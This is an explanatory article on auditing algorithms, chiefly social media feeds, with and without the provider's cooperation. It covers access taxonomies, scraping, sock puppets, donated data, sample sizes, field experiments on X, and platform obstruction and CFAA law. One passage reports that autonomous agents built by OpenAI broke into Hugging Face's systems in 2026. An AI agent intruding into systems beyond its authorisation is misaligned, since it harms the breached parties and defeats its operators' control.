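# Auditing algorithms with and without the provider's cooperation

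## What is an algorithm audit, and how much can a provider cooperate?

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of how an automated system behaves. The system may be a social media feed, a tool that ranks job applicants, a model that selects welfare claims for fraud checks, or a chatbot. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, define an audit as an empirical study that compares a system's performance with what people expect of it, as part of a wider effort to hold someone to account. The company or public body that runs the system is its *provider* (or *platform*, when the system is an online service). Some auditors work from what an ordinary user can see, while others get data, code, interviews with engineers or the model itself from the provider.

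### Two traditions and a muddle of names

One source of the term "algorithm audit" is the "audit study", which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists used the same method to study hiring. They sent employers CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, such as Emily or Lakisha, and compared the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They noted that a housing audit estimated discrimination across many landlords without focusing on any one of them, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets a single company, which is likely to fight back.

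The other approach to defining an audit draws on accounting. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, treat an audit as formal assurance that an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, want the auditor to check a system against published criteria and reach a definite result, such as a pass or a fail. They value tests by outsiders who lack adequate access, but do not count them as audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise define auditing of the most capable AI systems as requiring deep access to non-public information.

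There is a case for this strict definition, since a certificate based only on public information provides little assurance. But it would exclude most of the research called algorithm auditing. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 176 auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code directly. Most empirical work on feeds infers the algorithm's behaviour from its outputs. The broader definition also leaves open how much access an audit needs, which the strict one settles in advance.

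Terms for auditors are even less consistent. An *internal* audit is done by the provider's own staff, a *contracted* audit by outsiders the provider hires, and an *independent* audit by people with no contract with the provider, such as academics, journalists or regulators. Much of the literature instead uses "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party", and only "first-party" is used consistently. Hartmann and colleagues use "second-party" for firms that contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reserves the term for a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency buying the system, or someone that counterparty hires. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) uses it for customers and for other teams inside the same organisation. A consultant paid by the provider can therefore be second-party in one paper and third-party in another.

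Who pays the auditor does not determine independence either. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor paid by the provider independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as a ban on selling other services to the same client. Hartmann and colleagues are more suspicious and warn that contractors may cater to the client.

Among audits by outsiders, the line that matters most for data collection runs between external and collaborative ones. In an *external audit*, outsiders use only what they can observe or collect without the provider's help. In a *collaborative audit*, the provider gives them data, tests, documents or access to the system, either by choice or because a law obliges it to. (Older papers use the second term differently. Sandvig and colleagues call an audit "collaborative" when volunteers act as testers, with no help from the platform at all.)

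### A feed under suspicion

Suppose critics suspect a social media feed of favouring posts from one side of politics. This is plausible, since *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites findings that the algorithmic timeline of X, formerly Twitter, amplifies right-leaning political content. What would an auditor want to see?

X has published much of the code for its feed. As Bekavac and Mayer describe it, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts when a user opens the For You timeline. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests and interactions find the others. Ranking models then predict how the user will engage with each candidate. Filters before and after ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and recommendation modules.

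To test whether a feed favors one political side, an auditor needs to know which posts it showed, who saw each one, and which accounts those people follow. Suppose 60 of every 100 political posts on users' screens lean right (the numbers are invented). This alone wouldn't show that the algorithm favors the right, because the users may follow mostly right-leaning accounts, and a feed in date order would then look much the same.

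An auditor who can also see the candidate posts can compare them with the posts displayed. If 40 of every 100 political posts among the candidates leaned right and 60 of every 100 displayed did, the stages after candidate selection raised the right's share by a factor of 1.5 (60/40). But the platform also chose the candidates. If only 30 of every 100 political posts it could have picked leaned right, candidate selection had already raised the share by a factor of about 1.33 (40/30), and the whole system doubled it (60/30). An auditor who sees only the candidates and the final feed will report 1.5 and miss the earlier rise from 30 to 40. Which baseline is fair is partly a political question, so access alone can't settle it.

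Scores help the auditor locate the skew. If left- and right-leaning candidate posts score alike but more of the left-leaning ones disappear, the auditor can examine the filters. If the scores differ, the auditor looks for the reason, which will rarely be a line of code that mentions politics. Bekavac and Mayer recount a 2023 report that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in X's ranking. With weights like these, the feed will promote one side's posts if they start more arguments, even without a political rule.

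Hardly any auditor gets full information about what was shown, to whom, from which candidates, with what scores, and why. Schemes for classifying access are attempts to describe which parts of this information are missing.

### Four ways of classifying access

Sandvig and colleagues sorted audits by research design, and their five designs remain the usual starting point:

- In a *code audit*, researchers read the algorithm itself.
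- In a *noninvasive user audit*, they ask users what they saw, or users agree to share their records.
- In a *scraping audit*, a script sends repeated requests to the platform and saves the results.
- In a *sock puppet audit*, software runs accounts that imitate users with chosen traits.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, people rather than programs act as the testers.

When applied to the feed, the last four designs all recover what the platform showed and, to varying degrees, who saw it, but none recovers candidates or scores. Only the code audit needs something from inside the company, and Sandvig and colleagues doubted that companies would hand it over. They left out designs that involve questioning the platform because they thought a guilty platform would be unlikely to admit it. Their list therefore covers working without the provider in much more detail than working with it.

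*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits of AI models by how much access the auditor has to the model's internals. With *black-box* access, the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind an output or some of the activations (the intermediate values a neural network computes). With *white-box* access, the auditor can see the whole model, including its weights (the learned parameters) and activations, and can retrain it on new examples. With *de facto white-box* access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

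Their remaining category, *outside-the-box* access, covers information about the system: source code, training data, documentation, results of internal tests. It does not sit on the same scale as the others. An auditor with every design document and no way to query the model has outside-the-box access and not even black-box access. (The title gives away the side Casper and colleagues take on whether queries suffice, which other researchers dispute.)

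Koshiyama and colleagues thought black and white too coarse, and proposed seven levels. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the real data used to train and validate it, *y* for the true outcomes, *θ* for the model's parameters and *L* for the objective it learned to optimise. The levels then build up piece by piece:

1. Process access: no contact with the model, only checklists and information about how it was developed.
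2. Model access: the auditor can call *f*, but only on made-up inputs.
3. Input access: the auditor can compute *f*(*x*) on the real data.
4. Outcome access: *f*(*x*) together with *y*.
5. Parameter control: the auditor can also change *θ* and watch the results move.
6. Learning goal: *L* as well, which is enough to refit the model without knowing what type of model it is.
7. White-box: everything.

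Each level of access allows different tests. For example, if a ranking model predicts whether a user will reply to a post, an auditor at level 3 can compare its average predictions for left- and right-leaning posts. At level 4, the auditor also knows who replied and can check whether the model overestimates replies to one side's posts. Koshiyama and colleagues place New York City's rule on bias audits of hiring tools at level 4, because comparing outcomes between groups requires that level of access.

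However, a single ladder of access levels works only if auditors who get more of one kind of access also get more of every other kind. An auditor who has the source code but cannot run the model does not fit well on it.

*A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025), a working paper from the German research institute WIK, divides audit methods into black-box methods, which need no support from the platform, and platform-supported methods, where the support may be voluntary or legally required. Four of Sandvig's designs are black-box methods, while the code audit is largely platform-supported. Support also changes familiar methods, since a platform can recruit survey participants, and scraping may become unnecessary when the platform already stores the records.

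The schemes overlap enough to translate between them, but they use some of the same words differently. Casper and colleagues use "black-box" to describe what the auditor sees, while Harpenau and colleagues use it to mean that nobody at the provider is helping. An evaluator who queries an unreleased model under contract is doing a black-box audit in the first sense but not the second. "Grey-box" also varies. In Koshiyama's scheme it means level 4 (real data with true outcomes), but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, with no view of the model's internals.

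### Reach, permission and conditions

Much of the confusion about "level of access" arises because the phrase combines three separate facts: reach, permission and conditions. *Reach* is what the auditor can get at. *Permission* is who decides whether the auditor gets it. This may be the provider or a regulator (as when a national authority approves a researcher under the EU's Digital Services Act), but reading a public page requires nobody's permission. *Conditions* are terms such as deadlines, secrecy agreements or a provider's right to edit the report. *Sanctioned access* is access that a provider or regulator has expressly approved, usually with conditions.

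An auditor's depth of access and the provider's cooperation often go together in practice. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists typical pairings: white-box access for internal teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, and black-box for outside researchers. The list is a fair description of common practice, but deeper access does not necessarily mean that the provider is more cooperative.

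Bekavac and Mayer audited X's feed by reading the code X had published. They read a repository of roughly 615,000 lines and followed posts through candidate selection, ranking and filtering. This gave them more access than feed researchers usually get, but it was incomplete because the release leaves out model weights and live settings. X chose to publish the code, but nobody at X had to approve the audit, and no engineer answered questions. X also can't withdraw the version they studied, because a public archive holds a permanent copy.

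A research API is an interface through which approved researchers' software requests data from the platform. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) gives the example of an interface that takes a search term and returns the number of matching posts. An auditor can use it to count the posts that mention a political party, but cannot tell whether the feed showed any of them to anyone. Even this limited access depends on the platform, which built the interface and can close it. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers studied Twitter more than any other social network because its API was formerly open.

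The conditions of an audit can vary even when its reach and permission stay the same. In 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Calling this "on-site access" would be accurate but misleading, because the label leaves out these restrictions.

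*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it as distinct. It then combines model access and information into three overall levels to make them easier to communicate. That is a reasonable trade-off if readers remember what each level combines. The table below instead classifies only reach, leaving permission and conditions open for each row.

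| Level | What the auditor could get in the feed example | Black/grey/white scheme | Seven-level scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Posts that sock puppets, volunteers or scrapers see | Black-box | Level 2 at most |
| Supplied data | Records of posts shown and to whom; sometimes candidates and scores | Black-box; grey-box if scores are included | Parts of levels 3 and 4, without the ability to run the model |
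| Queries or experiments run by the provider | Scores for a test set of posts; results from users given a different ranking | Black-box or grey-box, depending on what the provider returns | Levels 2 to 5 |
| Code, documents and staff | Ranking rules, design decisions, internal test results, engineers' explanations | Outside-the-box | Level 1 for process documents; full model details only at level 7 |
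| Model internals | Parameters and activations of the ranking models | Grey-box to white-box | Level 7, with parts at levels 5 and 6 |

The rows run roughly from less to more disclosure, but an auditor can have the access described in one row without the access in the rows above it. Readers of X's repository, for example, have much of the code but no records of what the feed showed to whom, so they would still need sock puppets or volunteers to find out whether the feed favoured one party last week.

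## What can auditors learn without the provider's help?

Without the provider's help, an auditor can still use the system as the public does and record its output. The records may come from a script with no user identity, from accounts the auditor controls, or from volunteers who already use the platform. Surveys and advertising statistics give indirect evidence when nobody can record the output.

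### Scraping

A scraper sends a service automated requests and saves the results. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes an audit that sent several search engines the same 62 keywords to compare the range of sources in their results. The auditor gets a record of what each service displayed on certain dates to a visitor with little or no history.

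Scraping works best when the provider has made a promise that a program can check. Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a flight-search site that claims to rank flights by price. The auditor turns this claim into a rule that no flight may appear above a cheaper one. The scraper then runs searches and compares the flights in each list. One pair in the wrong order is enough to prove the claim false.

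Finding no violation proves much less than finding one, because nobody can try every route on every date. If *N* randomly chosen searches reveal no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 3/*N* (the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05). After 300 such searches, up to one search in a hundred could still break the rule. This bound doesn't hold if the auditor picked the searches by hand.

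Many sites promise only "relevance", which gives the auditor no rule to check. The auditor can collect many rankings, build a model that imitates the site and study the model instead. Le Merrer and colleagues think courts would give such evidence little weight, and see it as more useful to whistleblowers.

Scrapers can also break after a small, legitimate change to a page's layout, the Ada Lovelace Institute warns. The bigger problem for auditing feeds is that a script with no history of use receives a version of the service that few real users see.

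### Sock puppets

A sock puppet is a script that poses as a user. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used sock puppets to audit YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan. Each puppet was an automated Firefox browser set to Kyrgyz, running on a machine physically in the country. It opened the homepage, searched for terms and watched videos, saving every recommendation from the homepage, search results, autoplay queue and sidebar. The audit used each puppet only once, so that the history from one run could not affect the next.

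Sock puppets without a history show what a system recommends before it has any data about the user. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used over 12,000 sessions with such puppets to study YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign, letting autoplay choose four further videos in each session. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) argues that the main benefit of automated audits is that they show a system's defaults without any user's activity obscuring them.

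To study personalisation, the auditor has to give the puppet a history and then check that the platform's recommendations reflect it. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers first had accounts passively watch partisan election videos, but TikTok's recommendations hardly changed. They then trained 25 accounts on matched left- and right-leaning channels and inspected each account's recommendations before relying on it. Because TikTok videos play as soon as they load, looking at the feed can change it, so the team had to collect recommendations without registering a "watch". On Instagram, *You See It, They Don't* (2026) found that following a list of politicians was enough to give an account a visibly partisan feed.

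An auditor can train groups of puppet accounts on different content and compare the recommendations each group gets. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) ran 323 such experiments for *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, using accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. They fed the accounts partisan videos and logged about 394,000 views between April and November 2024. Accounts with a Republican history got about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts with a Democratic history. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing party than the Republican accounts did.

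Two identical accounts never get quite the same feed, so the auditor also needs to know how much feeds differ by chance. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, measured this noise by running pairs of bots that behaved identically. In other pairs, the bots differed in one respect, such as location, watching time or liking.

A harder problem is that people of different ages or genders also behave differently, and scripts that imitate them usually do too. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, set out to separate the two. Write *Y* for an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, *S* for something the platform can see, such as a declared age, and *π* for the rule that decides how the account behaves. A typical audit estimates

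E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, *π*₁] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, *π*₀],

which mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour. Morosini and colleagues use the same *π* in both terms, so only the visible signal changes.

An audit of X in November 2024 used 1,120 accounts. For each post, the language model GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, according to one of 14 personas. Each persona had 80 accounts: 20 with a baseline profile, and 20 each with a different age, gender or location. Over more than 200,000 exposures, the algorithmic For You feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological Following feed.

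Changing age, gender or location had almost no effect on average. These changes appeared to affect some personas, however, in different directions, and statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that all personas responded alike. But only about twice as many persona-level effects were significant as chance would produce, so roughly half of the significant effects may be false positives.

A more general weakness of puppets is that they rely on guesses about how people behave. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that some systems may detect puppets and treat them differently, and that most platforms' terms forbid them. Auditors can partly check puppets by comparing them with real users, as *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) did by pairing automated Twitter accounts with similar existing ones.

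Results also go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months rerunning TikTok audits from more than three years earlier. One of the original studies had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025 watching time had the most influence. The team then requested the data TikTok held on their bots, which suggested that in some scenarios the system may have ignored the bots' likes and follows. Following someone through the website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. The different result therefore doesn't establish that TikTok changed its algorithm. The choice of metric could also reverse a finding. These problems should lower confidence in any single puppet audit, especially an old one.

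### Donated data and browser extensions

Using data from real users avoids the problem of imitating them with bots. One way users can donate data is to request their own records from the platform, as EU data-protection law (the GDPR) entitles them to do, and pass the file on. The provider must compile the file for the user but has no dealings with the auditor. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study by Zannettou and colleagues that used such donations from 347 TikTok users to measure how often people press "like" and how much of each video they watch. The users left most videos unfinished, whereas Mosnar's bots, by default, watched every video to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first.

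The other way is a browser extension, which saves the page as the volunteer sees it. This captures the order of posts on the screen and doesn't depend on what the platform includes in an export, but it doesn't record what volunteers see on their phones. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2021 that researchers had only shown the method to work on desktop computers, and the extensions in the two experiments described below were still for desktop browsers.

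Donated data shows what happened to real people, but seldom why. If conservatives' records contain more conservative posts, the accounts they follow may again explain the difference, and the auditor can't test what they would have seen had they followed others. Sorting volunteers by what they like or share makes the cause even harder to identify, because the feed has already influenced which posts they could like or share. A puppet account avoids this problem because the auditor sets its politics before it receives any posts.

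Data donations and sock-puppet accounts provide different evidence, and neither can simply replace the other. A donation study records what real users experience, though only those who volunteer, and may find that a problem reaches them. A puppet study can then look for the cause by varying one factor at a time between simulated users. The auditor can also randomly assign the volunteers to different conditions.

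### Surveys and advertiser tools

Auditors can use surveys to learn about effects that a scraper cannot record. If a platform removes a post before the scraper arrives, the person who wrote it can still report the removal. Harpenau and colleagues cite a study of content moderation whose researchers chose a survey because they could not get the platforms' moderation logs. Surveys can also measure how a feed affects people's anger or their views on a policy.

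Surveys are weak evidence about an algorithm because people forget, give answers that make them look good, and guess at causes they cannot see. For example, a user who says a platform is hiding their posts may be right, or other users may just not find the posts interesting.

In a more structured version, which Harpenau and colleagues call an end-user audit, people label a small number of posts, for instance as toxic or not. Software uses each person's labels to predict how that person would label a much larger set, and shows where the platform's classifier disagrees. This can reveal errors that matter to a minority and that don't show up when the classifier is compared with standard labels, but the auditor needs the classifier's output.

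Auditors can also learn from the statistics that platforms give advertisers. Suppose an auditor buys two job ads, one for nurses and one for lorry drivers, and runs them at the same time with the same budget and target audience. Suppose the platform then reports that women made up 70% of the people who saw the first ad and 30% of those who saw the second. Since the targeting was identical, the gap arose when the platform chose whom to show each ad, probably based on predictions about who would respond.

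This method can measure delivery across a large population of real users, which puppets can't. But the figures come from the platform and cover only the categories it reports. If the advertiser's page breaks viewers down only by age and gender, the auditor can't directly compare delivery by race. Harpenau and colleagues cite a review that found this kind of repurposing only in audits of advertising.

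### How many accounts are enough?

Suppose an auditor suspects that political posts make up 12% of the feed for one group of accounts and 10% for another. The 10% is realistic, since political posts made up about 9.7% of the TikTok feed that a sock puppet recorded for *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). How much data would the auditor need to detect the difference?

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (two-sided significance), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (power). These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84. If every post were independent of every other, each group would need

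*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,830 posts.

At 100 posts per account that would be only 39 accounts. But posts in the same feed resemble each other, because an account that follows politicians will get political posts all day. The *intra-account correlation*, *ρ*, is the share of the variation between posts that comes from differences between accounts. With *m* posts per account, the required sample grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

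1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95.

With *ρ* at 0.05, each group needs about 22,800 posts, or about 229 accounts.

Scrolling further barely reduces the number of accounts needed. At 200 posts per account, the auditor still needs 210 accounts per group, and the number never falls below about 192 however many posts each account views. The correlation, *ρ*, has a much larger effect. At 100 posts per account, the auditor would need 77 accounts per group if *ρ* were 0.01 and 418 if it were 0.10, so *ρ* is worth estimating in a small pilot first.

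*You See It, They Don't* used four accounts. That can show that Instagram orders comments differently for different users, but it can't separate a small political effect from the quirks of one account. Even Morosini's large study had only 20 accounts for each combination of persona and profile. On the assumptions above, groups of 20 could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 17%, but not one to 12%. (Their design does somewhat better than this, because it compares two feeds within the same account, which removes some of the variation between accounts.)

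### Two experiments on X

Outside researchers can establish cause and effect in real people by recruiting volunteers who agree to have their feeds changed and randomly assigning the changes. Two teams have done this on X without the company's cooperation.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the order of posts in participants' feeds for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted it and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

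The team ran two trials in parallel. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added extra hostile posts at random positions. Each trial had a control group whose feed kept its original order. The first three days served as a baseline, and the changes ran for the next seven.

Before the change, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw. Pushing them down the feed cut exposure by 91%, and adding more raised it by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a 2024 preprint, reports that seeing fewer hostile posts warmed these feelings by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more cooled them by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years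 of change in American partisan feeling. Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the two trials moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause.

While browsing, participants also reported less anger and sadness when the extension demoted hostile posts, and more when it added them. These effects no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment.

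The sample included only desktop users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political, and 66% of them were Democrats. On one of the two recruitment services, 4,293 people began the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because the others had the wrong device or browser. The last survey came a day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

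The experiment also gives some idea of how misleading puppets and surveys can be. People in the control groups liked about one post in 20, whereas Morosini's prompt nudged its agents to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing, while others described changes the researchers had not made.

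Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own feed in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the design tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

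Switching it on moved opinions to the right. The comparison involves about 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed. Those assigned to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

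The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party identification and feelings towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, which matches earlier experiments that academics ran with Meta's cooperation.

Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts then also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not undo its effect. This explanation is convincing but perhaps incomplete, because users who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways that the survey did not measure.

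A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for 784 participants at the start and 599 at the end. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common. The extension collected about 268,500 posts, but the researchers calculated margins of error by participant, for the same reason that the example above counts accounts.

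Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that working without X's help limited their study. They had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used (85% said they had complied always or most of the time). Their sample was too small to test reliably how effects differed between groups, although the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them.

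Piccardi's experiment shows that the amount of hostility in a feed affects how people feel about the other party, but not whether X's ranking favours hostile posts. Gauthier's shows that X's feed, as it ran in 2023, changed opinions. That feed added posts from accounts people didn't follow, reordered the rest and demoted news, all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

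### What stays hidden

*Posts considered but not shown.* Piccardi's team could not see X's full stock of posts, so they had to take their extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Auditors who want to measure amplification face the same gap. They usually use the chronological feed as a baseline and compute

amplification = (share in algorithmic feed / share in chronological feed − 1) × 100%.

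If right-leaning posts make up 15% of the chronological feed and 18% of the algorithmic one, amplification is 20%. But the For You feed also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the figure therefore measures the combined effect of everything that changes when a user switches feeds, and can't isolate the effect of ranking. Kaufman's result for TikTok has the same limitation, because the accounts' logs don't include the videos that TikTok considered but didn't show.

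In Gauthier's data, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm may have picked posts that were already popular, or they may have become popular because it picked them. Each post's ranking score when the system chose it would help to distinguish these explanations, but it never appears on the screen.

Without the provider's help, auditors cannot observe the whole user population. Volunteers differ from other users, and even a random sample can miss rare harms. If a feed pushes dangerous content to one user in 10,000, a random sample of 4,965 people, the size of Gauthier's, has about a 61% chance of including no such user. Auditors can set up a puppet to imitate these users only if they already suspect that such users exist.

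Without the provider's help, auditors may not be able to learn the reason for an outcome. Morosini's team varied display names to signal gender, but could not verify that X infers gender from names. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, defend audits that use only inputs and outputs, but accept that such audits reveal neither what developers intended nor whether they followed good practice. If X's feed promotes conservative posts, a volunteer's screen could look the same whether the cause is that those posts attract more replies or that somebody at the company wanted them promoted.

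## How can a provider obstruct an audit it has not agreed to?

An external audit doesn't need the provider's permission, but the auditor has to use the provider's website, often through accounts that the provider can close. A provider that dislikes an audit can make the data harder to collect or threaten the auditors with legal action. It may also do either for ordinary reasons, such as fighting spam, so its motive is often hard to establish.

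### Blocks, page changes and closed interfaces

Platforms look for signs that a program is running an account, such as very fast requests, an internet address in a data centre, or dozens of accounts with identical browser settings. They can then demand a phone number, slow the account down or suspend it. LinkedIn blocks about 95 million scraping attempts a day, a figure repeated in the federal court ruling *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024).

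Suspensions can bias an audit as well as shrink its sample. Suppose an auditor runs 100 sock puppets to see how many receive extreme content, and the platform suspends 20 of them midway. If 24 of the remaining 80 receive it, the rate among those 80 is 30%. But the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 24% (if none of the suspended accounts would have received it) to 44% (if all of them would have). Observing the remaining accounts for longer doesn't narrow that range. A platform that quietly sends suspected bots a different feed does more damage, because the auditor doesn't know which accounts to discount.

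Changes to page code can stop browser extensions too. A tool that collects adverts may find them by searching the page for the word "Sponsored". If the platform splits the word into single letters with invisible characters between them, users see the same label but the tool finds no match. Facebook has disguised the label this way, which also defeats ad blockers. In January 2019, a change to Facebook's code stopped an extension that the news organisation ProPublica used to collect political adverts.

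Closing an API affects many more researchers at once. Twitter let academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free until 2023, when, under Elon Musk's ownership, it replaced free academic access with paid plans. One plan sold a million posts a month for $5,000, so collecting 10 million posts on it took ten months and cost $50,000.

In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered a replacement, but only to academics and non-profit researchers who applied successfully, which excluded most newsrooms.

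Audits that relied on browser extensions could continue. Piccardi's team, for example, ran its experiment on X a year after free access ended. The closures mainly hurt studies of how much false or hateful material a platform carries and how far that material spreads.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

A platform can also ban the researchers. The Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU) used a browser extension, installed by thousands of volunteers, to collect political adverts and Facebook's explanation of why each user was seeing them. Facebook's public advert archive left out these explanations. The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) recounts how the project grew out of the earlier work at ProPublica.

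On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, apps and pages. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons, which were that the project had scraped data without authorisation and that Facebook had to protect privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* quotes a more specific charge, that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and copied usernames and profile links, some of them not public. Facebook said this affected people who had never installed the extension.

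Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* reports the researchers' reply that they took care not to collect users' names, ID numbers or friend lists. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* adds that the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose adverts were already public. Both accounts can be true, since advertisers also have usernames and profiles. If so, the privacy at stake was mostly that of advertisers, who were paying for public attention.

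Facebook suggested that the FTC order had required the ban, but soon acknowledged that this was inaccurate. Samuel Levine, then acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, made the same point afterward in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. The order left room for exceptions for good-faith research. Senator Warner's office asked in a letter (2021) whether Facebook would now restore the researchers' access.

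Levine's letter removed one justification for the ban but did not reverse it. Facebook could still rely on its terms of service, and no court ruled on the dispute.

### Is breaking a website's rules a crime?

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1984, forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. Most large platforms' terms ban scraping and fake accounts. If breaking those terms makes access unauthorised, an auditor who runs a sock puppet commits a federal crime.

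In 2016 four academics, including Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*, joined a media company in suing the US government over the risk of being prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for breaking a site's terms. Some of them wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring sites to test for discrimination, and argued that punishing them for it would violate their freedom of speech. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, decided that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. Because this meant the research was not a crime, he dismissed the case without ruling on free speech.

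The researchers wanted this reading, but one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search. The Court left open whether a written policy, as opposed to a technical barrier such as a password, can ever make access unauthorised.

Auditors who use AI agents to run their accounts can't shift the legal risk to the software. An August 2026 report on Techdirt's *9th circuit* page describes an appeals court ruling that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. It may still be hard to tell which person did the accessing.

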